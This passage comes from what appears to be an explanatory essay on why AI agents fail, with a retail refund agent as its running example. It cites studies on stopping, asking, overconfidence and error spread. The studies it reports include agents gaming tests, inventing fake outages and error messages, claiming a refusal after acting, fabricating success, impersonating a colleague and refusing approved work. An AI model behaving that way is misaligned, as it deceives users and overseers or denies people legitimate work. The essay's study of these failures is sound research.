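| The broker's reply signalled success but had no order number, and the system recorded trades that never existed. | The operator, reading the journal | A reply without an order number counts as an error. |
| A missing program prevented the sale of options for 2.5 hours while the system kept retrying. | Code | The system checks for the program first and sends a distinct alert. |
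| A price feed supplied an invalid number. | Code | The system validates prices on arrival. |

In the third incident, ordinary software falsely reported success, much as a model might. The error used up five single-use trading rules on orders that did not exist. An agent that reviews its day using such a record could draw a sensible lesson from events that never happened.

### Why visible errors teach the wrong lesson

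AllPath's code checks could not show whether a new rule was better than the old one. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tests a check designed to do this. It simulates a credit business that screens company owners whose names match a sanctions list or a worrying news report. The screen flags a case if the owner's stake is large enough and otherwise clears it. Partway through the simulation, the regulator's interpretation changes, and the old screen starts to flag too many people. A program then proposes edits to the screen.

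Staff review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. They therefore see every false positive, where the screen flags someone it should have cleared, but only about one in twenty misses, where it clears someone it should have flagged. Suppose an edit removes *F* false positives and adds *M* misses. The changes in errors are

true errors: *M* − *F*

visible errors: 0.05 × *M* − *F*

The edit appears to help as long as *M* is less than 20 times *F*. A program that learns only from visible errors will therefore tend to loosen the screen, because its feedback includes every false positive it removes but few of the misses it causes.

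In one example, the regulator now wanted the screen to calculate ownership through a chain of companies, so that someone who owned half of a firm with a 40% stake counted as owning 20%. The program proposed an edit that would stop treating an official listing as grounds for a flag. On past cases, the edit would have removed 287 false positives and added only 4. But it would also have made the screen wrong on 864 of the 6,696 cases it had been getting right, mostly by clearing listed owners with large stakes. A 5% audit would have caught only about 43 of those errors.

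Akhtyamov's admission test rejected the edit. It runs each proposal on past cases with known answers and imposes two conditions. The first is a statistically reliable reduction in the error that the edit is meant to fix:

*g* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

Here *b* is the number of such errors the edit removes, *c* is the number it adds, and *n* is the number of cases where that kind of error is possible. The first condition is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for *g* is above zero. The second is that no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers become wrong. The proposed edit met the first condition, since *g* was (287 − 4)/4,561, or 6.2%, with an interval from 5.5% to 6.9%. It failed the second because it made 12.9% of the correct answers wrong. The program later proposed the right calculation, which made 0.31% wrong and passed the test.

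Over 90 simulated runs, the test accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. When the program could adopt any edit that reduced visible errors, it adopted 550, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the final screen missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed 79.7% on average, although its false positive rate was as low as a perfect update's.

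The test depends on past cases being labelled correctly. When Akhtyamov left them labelled under the old interpretation, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were the exact correction. Somebody has to write down the new rule and relabel the past cases before an agent can safely adapt to the rule. The 0.5% limit also blocked some good changes. In the hardest setting, the screen recovered in only half the runs with that limit, but in all of them with a limit of 1%.

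These results come from a random search over a fixed list of edits, using invented data and no language model. The list always included the correct edit, whereas a language model might never propose it, or might propose changes that the past cases do not cover. The absence of harmful admissions is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the separate cases came from the same history as those in the test. The argument about visible errors still applies wherever one kind of error is noticed more often than another.

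Refunds have this imbalance too. Customers will complain if the agent wrongly refuses them a refund, but probably not if it wrongly pays them one. An agent that learns from complaints and ratings will therefore drift towards paying, as the agent did in the simulation by Shao and colleagues. The retailer could correct for this by having clerks check a random 5% of paid refunds and counting each error they find as 20 errors.

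### Testing a lesson before saving it

Researchers have begun to apply similar tests to lessons that language models write. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) temporarily apply each lesson to three sets of cases: those it should help with, those that look similar but where it should not apply, and those the agent already handles correctly. This method would test the refund agent's lesson about late returns on a case where an upset customer has no valid claim before the agent could use the lesson with anyone else.

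In one run, the method saved 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 others that had helped with the cases they were meant for, mainly because they did too much damage in other cases. Across the experiments, 3.6% of saved lessons were harmful, compared with 10.6% when the researchers left out the lookalike cases. The method needs a reliable way to score each case. A retailer can score many refund decisions against what clerks decided in similar cases, but AllPath's operator had no way to know the future price of semiconductor shares.

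Learning from outcomes can also reduce errors. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) reports 13.1% fewer wrong refunds in a simulation where an agent started with badly outdated estimates and learned from delayed results. Those results came from randomly chosen trials, which avoids the bias towards visible errors. When the starting estimates were correct, learning made the overall results slightly worse.

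Deleting a bad lesson may not undo its effects. If the refund agent has already rewritten its refund tool to follow the lesson about late returns, the tool will keep paying those refunds after the lesson is deleted. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on blocking bad updates, but little on repairing the later changes they cause, or on whether the behaviour returns when the agent resumes learning. To find those later changes, the retailer would need a record of which lessons and cases each rule and tool came from.

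## Why agents carry on instead of stopping

An agent that has learned a bad lesson keeps issuing refunds until something stops it. Conventional software often stops itself. Engineers call a component "fail-stop" if it halts when it detects an error and does nothing more until someone restarts it. The rest of a system can usually cope better with a stopped component than with one that produces wrong results. For example, if an order number is missing, a fail-stop refund program halts. One customer has to wait, and an engineer finds the error in the log.

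This protection works only when something detects the error. Programs detect errors with simple tests, such as whether a field is empty or a value has the wrong type. If the model fills in a missing order number with an invented one in the right format, the number passes these tests and nothing triggers a stop. Software can detect the false number only by comparing it with the order database. Without that comparison, the agent stops only if the model's output ends the task.

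### When an agent should act

Whether stopping is the right choice depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a refund has a probability *p* of being right. A right one gains the retailer *G*, a wrong one loses it *L*, and asking a clerk costs *c*, after allowing for any benefit the retailer still gets when the clerk completes the case. Acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and asking is worth −*c*. The agent should therefore act only if

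*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*c*, which rearranges to *p* > (*L* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*)

If an agent saves $1 by handling an $80 refund correctly and loses $80 by getting it wrong, and asking a clerk costs $4, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 76/81, or about 94%. At 90% confidence, acting loses $7.10 on average, so the agent should ask. At 97%, it should act, because acting loses $1.43 on average and asking loses $4.

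| Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Cost of asking *c* | Act only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $80 | $4 | 93.8% |
| $1 | $80 | $20 | 74.1% |
| $1 | $8,000 | $4 | 99.94% |

If asking had no downside, the threshold would be *L*/(*G* + *L*). This is the confidence target that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests when the penalty for an error is *L*/*G*.

The cost of asking varies with how busy the clerks are. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention, and finds that an agent's best choice depends on how available the person is and what the other agents need. If a database fault made thousands of the retailer's cases doubtful at once, the clerks' queue would grow. If that raised the cost of asking to $20, the threshold would fall to 74%, and the agent would act on weaker grounds just when more of its cases were doubtful. The retailer would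 do better to set a minimum confidence that does not fall as the queue grows.

### Whether agents know their chances of success

How well the rule works depends on how accurate the value of *p* is. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models a series of work contracts on which failure was costly. The models made roughly rational choices given their estimates of their chances of success, and their results depended mainly on how accurate those estimates were.

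In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent running the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random estimates would give 50%.

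| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |

Before the work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. An agent with such estimates would exceed the 94% threshold on nearly every task but fail most of them.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates with a standard statistical method, which reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success to about one percentage point. But rescaling doesn't make the estimates better at separating successes from failures. If a GPT agent gave every task a 35% chance, matching its actual success rate, it would ask a person every time, and the threshold wouldn't distinguish between tasks. Estimates made during the work were no more useful, because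 Claude's confidence fell on 97% of the tasks, by similar amounts whether it was heading for success or failure.

Telling the reviewer to search for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45%. With GPT, confidence fell equally for good and bad solutions. With Gemini and Claude, it fell more for bad ones, although chance could explain that difference in a sample of 100 tasks.

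Training may produce better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model when its confidence at each step matched the task's eventual outcome. In one simulated environment, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. But an estimate that may be off by 12 points is still too imprecise for a threshold of 94%.

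The retailer can also estimate *p* from its own records by counting how often the agent was right in similar cases. To be 95% sure that the agent exceeds the threshold for $80 refunds, the retailer would need about 50 checked cases in a row without an error. For $8,000 refunds it would need about 4,800, and few retailers have that many comparable cases.

### Why models prefer to continue

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents proceed without good grounds because almost everything that shapes them rewards it, an incentive they call "compliance bias". In training, human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, and the model learns this preference. Benchmarks then reinforce the bias. One checks only the final state of a database, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that looked it up. Another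 limits the number of steps, so an agent that pauses to check may run out. Companies then judge deployed agents by completion rates and the number of turns they take, and every question an agent asks makes both figures look worse.

This argument fits the evidence on how training affects abstention. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. The researchers also compared two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. Reasoning training improved accuracy but reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it targeted.

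The reasoning models often noticed the problem and expressed doubt in their written reasoning, but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that such models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier and concern questions rather than actions, but they suggest that better detection of doubt is not enough if training also teaches a model to answer anyway.

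Instructions also affect whether an agent stops. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The effect was smaller on more complex tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under the loose prompt and 54% under the stricter one.

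The harness may also give the model no easy way to stop. In *ImpossibleBench*, the harness returned each failed solution with details of the failed tests and let the model try again, up to ten times. This raised the average cheating rate from 33% with a single attempt to 38%. The refund system would create similar pressure if it sent back every rejected payment for another attempt and had no way to refer a case to a clerk.

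An agent that has started a task has another reason to continue, since stopping halfway can leave a customer worse off than finishing or never starting. *AgentAbstain* includes a request to cancel a flight and rebook, with contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. The benchmark pairs each task with a nearly identical one in which the agent should decline, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly in 81% of the cases that called for action and abstained correctly in 59% of the cases that called for abstaining.

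The agents had often seen the reason to stop. When the warning sign emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after it had appeared in a tool's result. Agents were not significantly more careful when their actions would change something. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 2.6% of the cases where they should have abstained, agents took the action and then said they had refused. The benchmark does not show whether having started a task made the agents keep going, because it did not compare agents already working on a task with agents that faced the same warning at the outset.

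### The cost of stopping too often

An agent that asks about everything never pays the wrong customer, but it saves the retailer no work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore tested for unnecessary questions as well as failures to ask. They simulated 144 requests about staff bonuses and computer servers. Of these, 120 lacked something necessary, such as which of two employees named Sarah should receive a bonus. The other 24 were complete, and the user had approved them.

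The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, the prompt told the agent to work efficiently and not delay. In another, it told the agent to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive operations. The last added a checkpoint, software that blocks a tool call when required information or approval is missing. Each table cell gives the share of hazardous requests that the arrangement stopped, then the share of safe requests that the agent completed.

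| Model | Told not to delay | Told to be careful | Careful prompt and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The results only partly support the idea of compliance bias. Llama carried on too readily, as expected, but Claude Opus 4.6 held back on most of the safe requests even when told not to delay. The paper describes these as opposite forms of the same bias. Calling them different faults seems clearer, since an agent that declines approved work is not being too compliant. Because the prompt told agents not to delay, the results in the first column partly measure obedience to that instruction.

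The cost of needless stops becomes clear if the retailer's figures are applied to these rates. Suppose that 2% of refund requests are hazardous, that every stop costs $4 of a clerk's time, and that GPT-4o behaves as it did in the test. Leaving out the $1 gains, the cost of handling 100 requests would be:

| Arrangement | If a wrong refund costs $80 | If it costs $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never stops | $160 | $16,000 |
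| Told not to delay | $161 | $7,550 |
| Told to be careful | $409 | $3,050 |
| Careful prompt and checkpoint | $56 | $1,640 |
| The agent always asks a clerk | $400 | $400 |

For $80 refunds, the careful prompt costs more than twice as much as never stopping, and slightly more than sending every case to a clerk. For $8,000 refunds, always asking is cheapest. A retailer therefore needs to know how much a wrong action costs before choosing how cautious its agent should be.

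The checkpoint's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. There were only 24 safe requests, so each one accounts for about four percentage points. The checkpoint arrangement also added an instruction not to ask again once the user had approved, which could explain some of the recovery in completed work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the 9–12.5% of hazardous cases the checkpoint missed to agents that declined without calling a tool. If so, some of those cases did no harm, because an agent cannot make a payment without calling the payment tool.

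### Rules that leave no honest answer

Sometimes the rules forbid every honest way of stopping. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested GPT-4o in this position. It played a bank agent that had to help customers with their bills, while ordinary software blocked its access to billing. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers raised the pressure in levels and ruled out honest responses one at a time. Level 5, for example, removed the billing data and penalised the agent for stepping out of its role. Level 6 prevented it from citing bank policy, and level 7 forbade it to take back earlier claims.

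At levels 0 to 3, the agent invented no obstacles in 360 turns. Instead, it revealed data it should have withheld, admitted to being an AI or sent the customer elsewhere. The researchers then ran eight sessions of 60 turns each, four at level 5 and four at level 7. The agent invented obstacles in six of the eight, starting between turns 11 and 32. It did so in 14 of the 240 turns at level 5 and 71 of the 240 at level 7.

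At level 5, the agent's prompt mentioned only a records screen that was still loading, but the agent told the customer about an "audit restriction" and later about a delayed hand-off between the customer record system and a billing module. At level 7, its screen showed fragments of error messages, and it completed one as "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout". In other sessions, a mortgage agent blamed a delay in synchronising interest rates, and a personnel agent blamed a payroll backlog.

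The prompts encouraged these inventions, although Rodríguez and colleagues call them spontaneous. Levels 2 and 3 had already allowed plausible explanations and hinted at evasive strategies, and level 7 supplied examples. The experiment shows what GPT-4o does when it has no honest options left and its instructions favour an excuse. It tested no other model and does not show how often a bank's agent would do this in normal service.

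The study was prompted by a stranger incident in an earlier test without these controls. A user who had not entered a one-time password repeatedly demanded billing information and finally threatened that the model's connection would "die". The agent replied with what looked like a Python error message containing a memory address, and gave two more when the user persisted. When the user offered to continue with the password, the agent resumed normal service. Rodríguez and colleagues report that no such errors had occurred anywhere in the system. The printed addresses also contain the letter "w", which real ones cannot, and this suggests that the harness was not passing on a genuine error as the agent's answer. This is the only case of a full simulated crash, as the controlled sessions never reproduced one.

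The researchers also tested whether correct information would make the agent honest again, by adding the customer's actual balance to its context at different turns. At level 5, the agent used the balance when they added it at turn 5, before the agent had invented anything. When they added it at turn 10, after one invented excuse, the agent acknowledged the balance but still claimed that the system had a problem. At turns 15 and 20, after three and six inventions, the agent ignored it. The agent also ignored the balance in both trials at level 7, where its rules forbade it to retract anything.

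These were six single trials, and the later ones differed in conversation length as well as the number of inventions. They still suggest that the retailer should not rely on a restored database to correct an agent that has spent ten minutes explaining an imaginary outage. A new session with the correct record would be safer.

One exception, at level 5, was an agent playing a compliance officer. It invented nothing because its formal role allowed it to say that it was not authorised to comment. Many companies tell customer-service agents to stay in character, conceal internal rules and avoid sending customers elsewhere. If the database fails, these instructions may leave the agent with nothing true to say. The retailer could prevent this by similarly allowing its agent always to say something like "I can't open your record, so a colleague will contact you."

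### Giving agents a way to stop

Giving agents an explicit option to quit can make them safer, especially if they are told when to use it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with unclear instructions and risky tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. A model rated the safety of each run from 0 to 3. Telling agents they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and telling them they must quit when they lacked the information to act safely raised it by 0.40.

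In one example, a user asked an agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note listed two addresses. When the agent only had the option to quit, it noticed the ambiguity, reasoned that being helpful meant completing the task, and sent the money to the first address. When it had the stricter instruction, it stopped and asked which address to use.

On average, the stricter instruction reduced helpfulness by only 0.03, but the effect varied widely, as these results show:

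| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

Several models that seldom quit became slightly more helpful, which offset the losses of others. Among the six proprietary models, whose safety improved most, helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average. Because every task was deliberately unclear, the experiment could not measure how often the instruction would make an agent quit a clear one. Caution can greatly reduce helpfulness, as when the careful prompt left GPT-4o completing only one of 24 safe requests.

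Zhong and colleagues got a larger effect by letting a model end an impossible programming task and flag it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, with relatively little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

An agent that lacks necessary information can avoid a wrong action by quitting, but asking the right question can also let it finish the task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person questions. Most of the gaps became apparent only after an agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts. When it had to ask for them, it solved 39%, the best result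 of the four models, and no model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks.

In the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. An agent had to close every gap to solve a task, so these results exaggerate the harm a single missed question would usually do.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, rewarding it for asking about more of the gaps and for asking relevant questions. The reward also discouraged unnecessary questions. An agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions would score only 14.5%. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

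## How an early error spreads through a long run

An agent that neither stops nor asks builds its later steps on whatever it assumed. The simplest estimate of the damage treats each step as a separate trial. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the run, then

probability that the run succeeds = *s*ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. At 99% per step, a simple refund that takes five steps would go right 95% of the time, but a disputed one that takes 40 steps only 67%.

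Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest run that an agent can complete with a given probability *r*:

*n* = ln *r* / ln *s*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore allows runs ten times as long.

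The formula holds only if agents never repair their mistakes, but they often do. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of those errors before they do harm. Only 0.1% of steps then cause lasting damage, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none, so a run of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time.

The formula also assumes a fixed number of steps, but runs that go wrong tend to get longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of the programming harness OpenHands were 31% longer than successful ones on one benchmark and 82.5% longer on another. Some of this difference may arise because harder tasks take longer and fail more often.

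### Errors that make later errors likelier

The formula also assumes that one error does not affect the chance of the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. The context contained a dictionary that gave each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

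Almost every model got the first turn right. But when the models answered without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused this decline, so the researchers replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate.

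Models did worse on turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced performance. They did worse still when the history contained more errors. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost no loss due to length, but errors in the history still made them do worse. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors "self-conditioning". They suggest that it arises because a language model produces likely continuations, and a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

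Models trained to reason before answering fared much better. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their training may have taught them to pursue the right answer rather than continue the pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Reasoning also helped models do longer calculations in a single turn. At a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could add no more than six.

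Other remedies were less reliable. Telling models to recheck their totals helped some early on, but the extra text filled the context sooner, and some models made new mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because the model needed just the latest total. An agent handling a disputed refund may need something the customer wrote an hour ago.

Self-conditioning does the most harm when one run contains many separate pieces of work. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 customers in the same context. It gets 1% of refunds wrong at first, but 5% once its context contains a mistake. The chance of 100 correct refunds is still 37%, because that depends only on avoiding the first error, but the expected number of wrong refunds rises from 1 to about 2.5. Starting a new context for each customer would prevent this increase.

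The experiment's scoring also shows a limit to what reasoning can fix. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. After one error, a model can therefore add correctly for 99 turns and still end with the wrong answer. Similarly, the refund agent can check the policy, calculate the amount and fill in the payment request correctly even though it has the wrong order.

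### How programming runs go wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, traced this kind of error through 1,794 programming runs. Seven models from 2025 attempted 89 tasks in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, then two people read the run and decided the final labels.

For each failed run, researchers marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. These came at median steps 7, 12 and 16 respectively, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The time available for a repair was one step or less in half the runs, but 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

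In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed but printed nothing, just as a successful move would. The agent then built the whole site in the wrong folder. It saw no error until step 23, when it tried to save its work and learned that it was not in a repository.

Unverified assumptions like this one caused 30.7% of the failures, more than any other kind of error. Missing knowledge caused 24%, and ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement caused 14.9%. Zhao and colleagues judged that in 57.9% of failures the agent could have avoided the error with information already available to it.

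A false assumption can also lead an agent to substitute a different result for the one required. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". Sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else. It then checked the new folder's access settings, which were correct, but this check could not reveal that the folder was in the wrong place.

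Once a run was past saving, the agent seldom stopped:

| What the agent mostly did next | Share of failed runs | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

Fabricated claims of success appeared in 26% of failed runs, counting those where the agent mostly did something else. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return. Confabulation can therefore be a result of failure as well as a cause.

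Among successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed recovery attempts. Signs of error appeared in about the same share of successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before the point of no return. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the agent had until the end of a successful run to respond, but often only a few steps before the point of no return in a failed one.

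The labels also depend on hindsight, since it is easier to call an error decisive when one knows that the run failed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) more directly estimates the chance of success from earlier points in a run by repeatedly continuing the run from each one. In 47 programming runs, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through, and no run was lost only at its last step. The early onset of failure therefore does not seem to be a product of hindsight.

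### Evidence that nobody used

Early errors would matter less if agents corrected them when they met contrary evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents share a task. Most of the tasks were questions that required web searches, files or calculations. For each run, the study identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

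These faults occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, it was a fabrication, such as a search result that no search had returned, or a placeholder like "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" passed to a tool as a real key. In another 11%, an agent misread or overlooked a result.

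Fabrications started 39% of the failures in CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of specialist agents, but only 7% in Magentic-One, which has a fixed team. These two systems supplied 88 of the 95 runs, so the overall figure of 26% is mostly an average of their rates.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, that evidence was already in the record when the error first appeared. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. They left it unused in 88%, including 41 runs in which an agent received it but never mentioned it and 19 in which an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

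Wang and colleagues take another example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague. When the run ended 81 turns later, it was still reporting that it was waiting for Alex to reply. The chat showed who had received the message, but the agent never revised its belief that it had asked Alex.

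### Why a new plan can keep the old belief

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the false state, and only four removed part of it.

If a plan fails because the agent's beliefs about the situation are wrong, a new plan based on the same beliefs will lead to a different action with the same flaw. Suppose the refund agent has invented order number 48213, and the payment tool returns a message that this order has already been refunded. The agent may decide that the tool is faulty and send the money by bank transfer. The new plan still relies on the invented order number, and it also bypasses a correct refusal.

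Magentic-One's coordinating agent kept a progress record to detect loops, which often worked. But its new plans typically changed the next action while keeping the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. To break it, the agent would have had to identify which of its beliefs the failure contradicted.

The study included only failed runs, which makes the absence of successful responses less surprising. If a new plan had removed the false belief, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The failed runs show how replanning can fail, but agents can also correct themselves, as they often did in the programming study.

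### Answers that no agent gave

Some of the wrong answers did not come from an agent. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in one public collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, which ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a "final answer" anyway.

The collection's human labelers attributed 4 of the 25 failures to the coordinating agent and the other 21 to another agent, usually the one that browsed the web. A researcher who used those labels to improve the web agent would have worked on the wrong component. Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the raw text of all 184 runs, so this result does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

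A refund harness could produce a similar error if it sent a standard "your refund is complete" message whenever a run ended, even when the model call had failed. An investigator should therefore find out which component wrote a false statement before attributing it to the model.

### Which controls might have worked

Wang and colleagues also judged which kinds of control could have both detected each error and acted on it. More than one control could apply to a run, but they named only one as the most direct:

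| Control | Could have worked | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
| Goal and limits fixed before the run | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the outside system | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule that stops a run making no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
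| Rules on actions, enforced during the run | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests of the result | 21% | 8 runs |
| Protocol for passing work between agents | 19% | 4 runs |
| Separation of information flows | 4% | 1 run |
| Saved state to restore | 1% | 0 runs |

Requiring a source was usually the most direct control because it would have blocked many fabrications at the start. In the refund system, such a rule would reject an order number that did not appear in any database reply or customer message.

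Restoring a saved state does badly in the table partly because it cannot detect the error it is meant to undo. Even if something else had detected the error, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule was at fault, and the restored agent would have followed it again.

These are judgements about what might have happened, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and no person has yet checked a sample of it. Claude placed the original fault within one step of the human label for the decisive error in 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible. The kind of fault was hardest to label, so the 26% figure for fabrications is less certain than the early onset of faults, which the programming studies also found.

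The study provides little evidence about consequences outside the agents' own systems. In 92 of the runs, no action changed a shared or third-party system. A false belief held by the refund agent would be harder to contain, since it could lead to a payment within a few steps.

### A vending business that closed itself

One of the best-documented collapses is in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which tested agents on running a simulated vending-machine business with $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. The agents ordered stock by email, set prices, and directed a second agent that filled the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it sold nothing.

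Suppliers' emails gave expected delivery dates, and the trouble began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived before they had. When it told the second agent to stock the machine, it received an error because the goods were not there. It could have waited, or checked the storeroom again later.

The agent treated the error as a system failure and looked for a support team that did not exist. It also treated ten days without sales as the condition for the business failing, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. It emailed imaginary executives about imminent collapse and then declared the business closed.

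The $2 fee continued because the agent had no way to close the business. The agent took the charge as theft and reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and the matter was now one for law enforcement. The harness repeated the instruction for nearly 700 more messages. By the agent's count, it still had $476 of its original $500.

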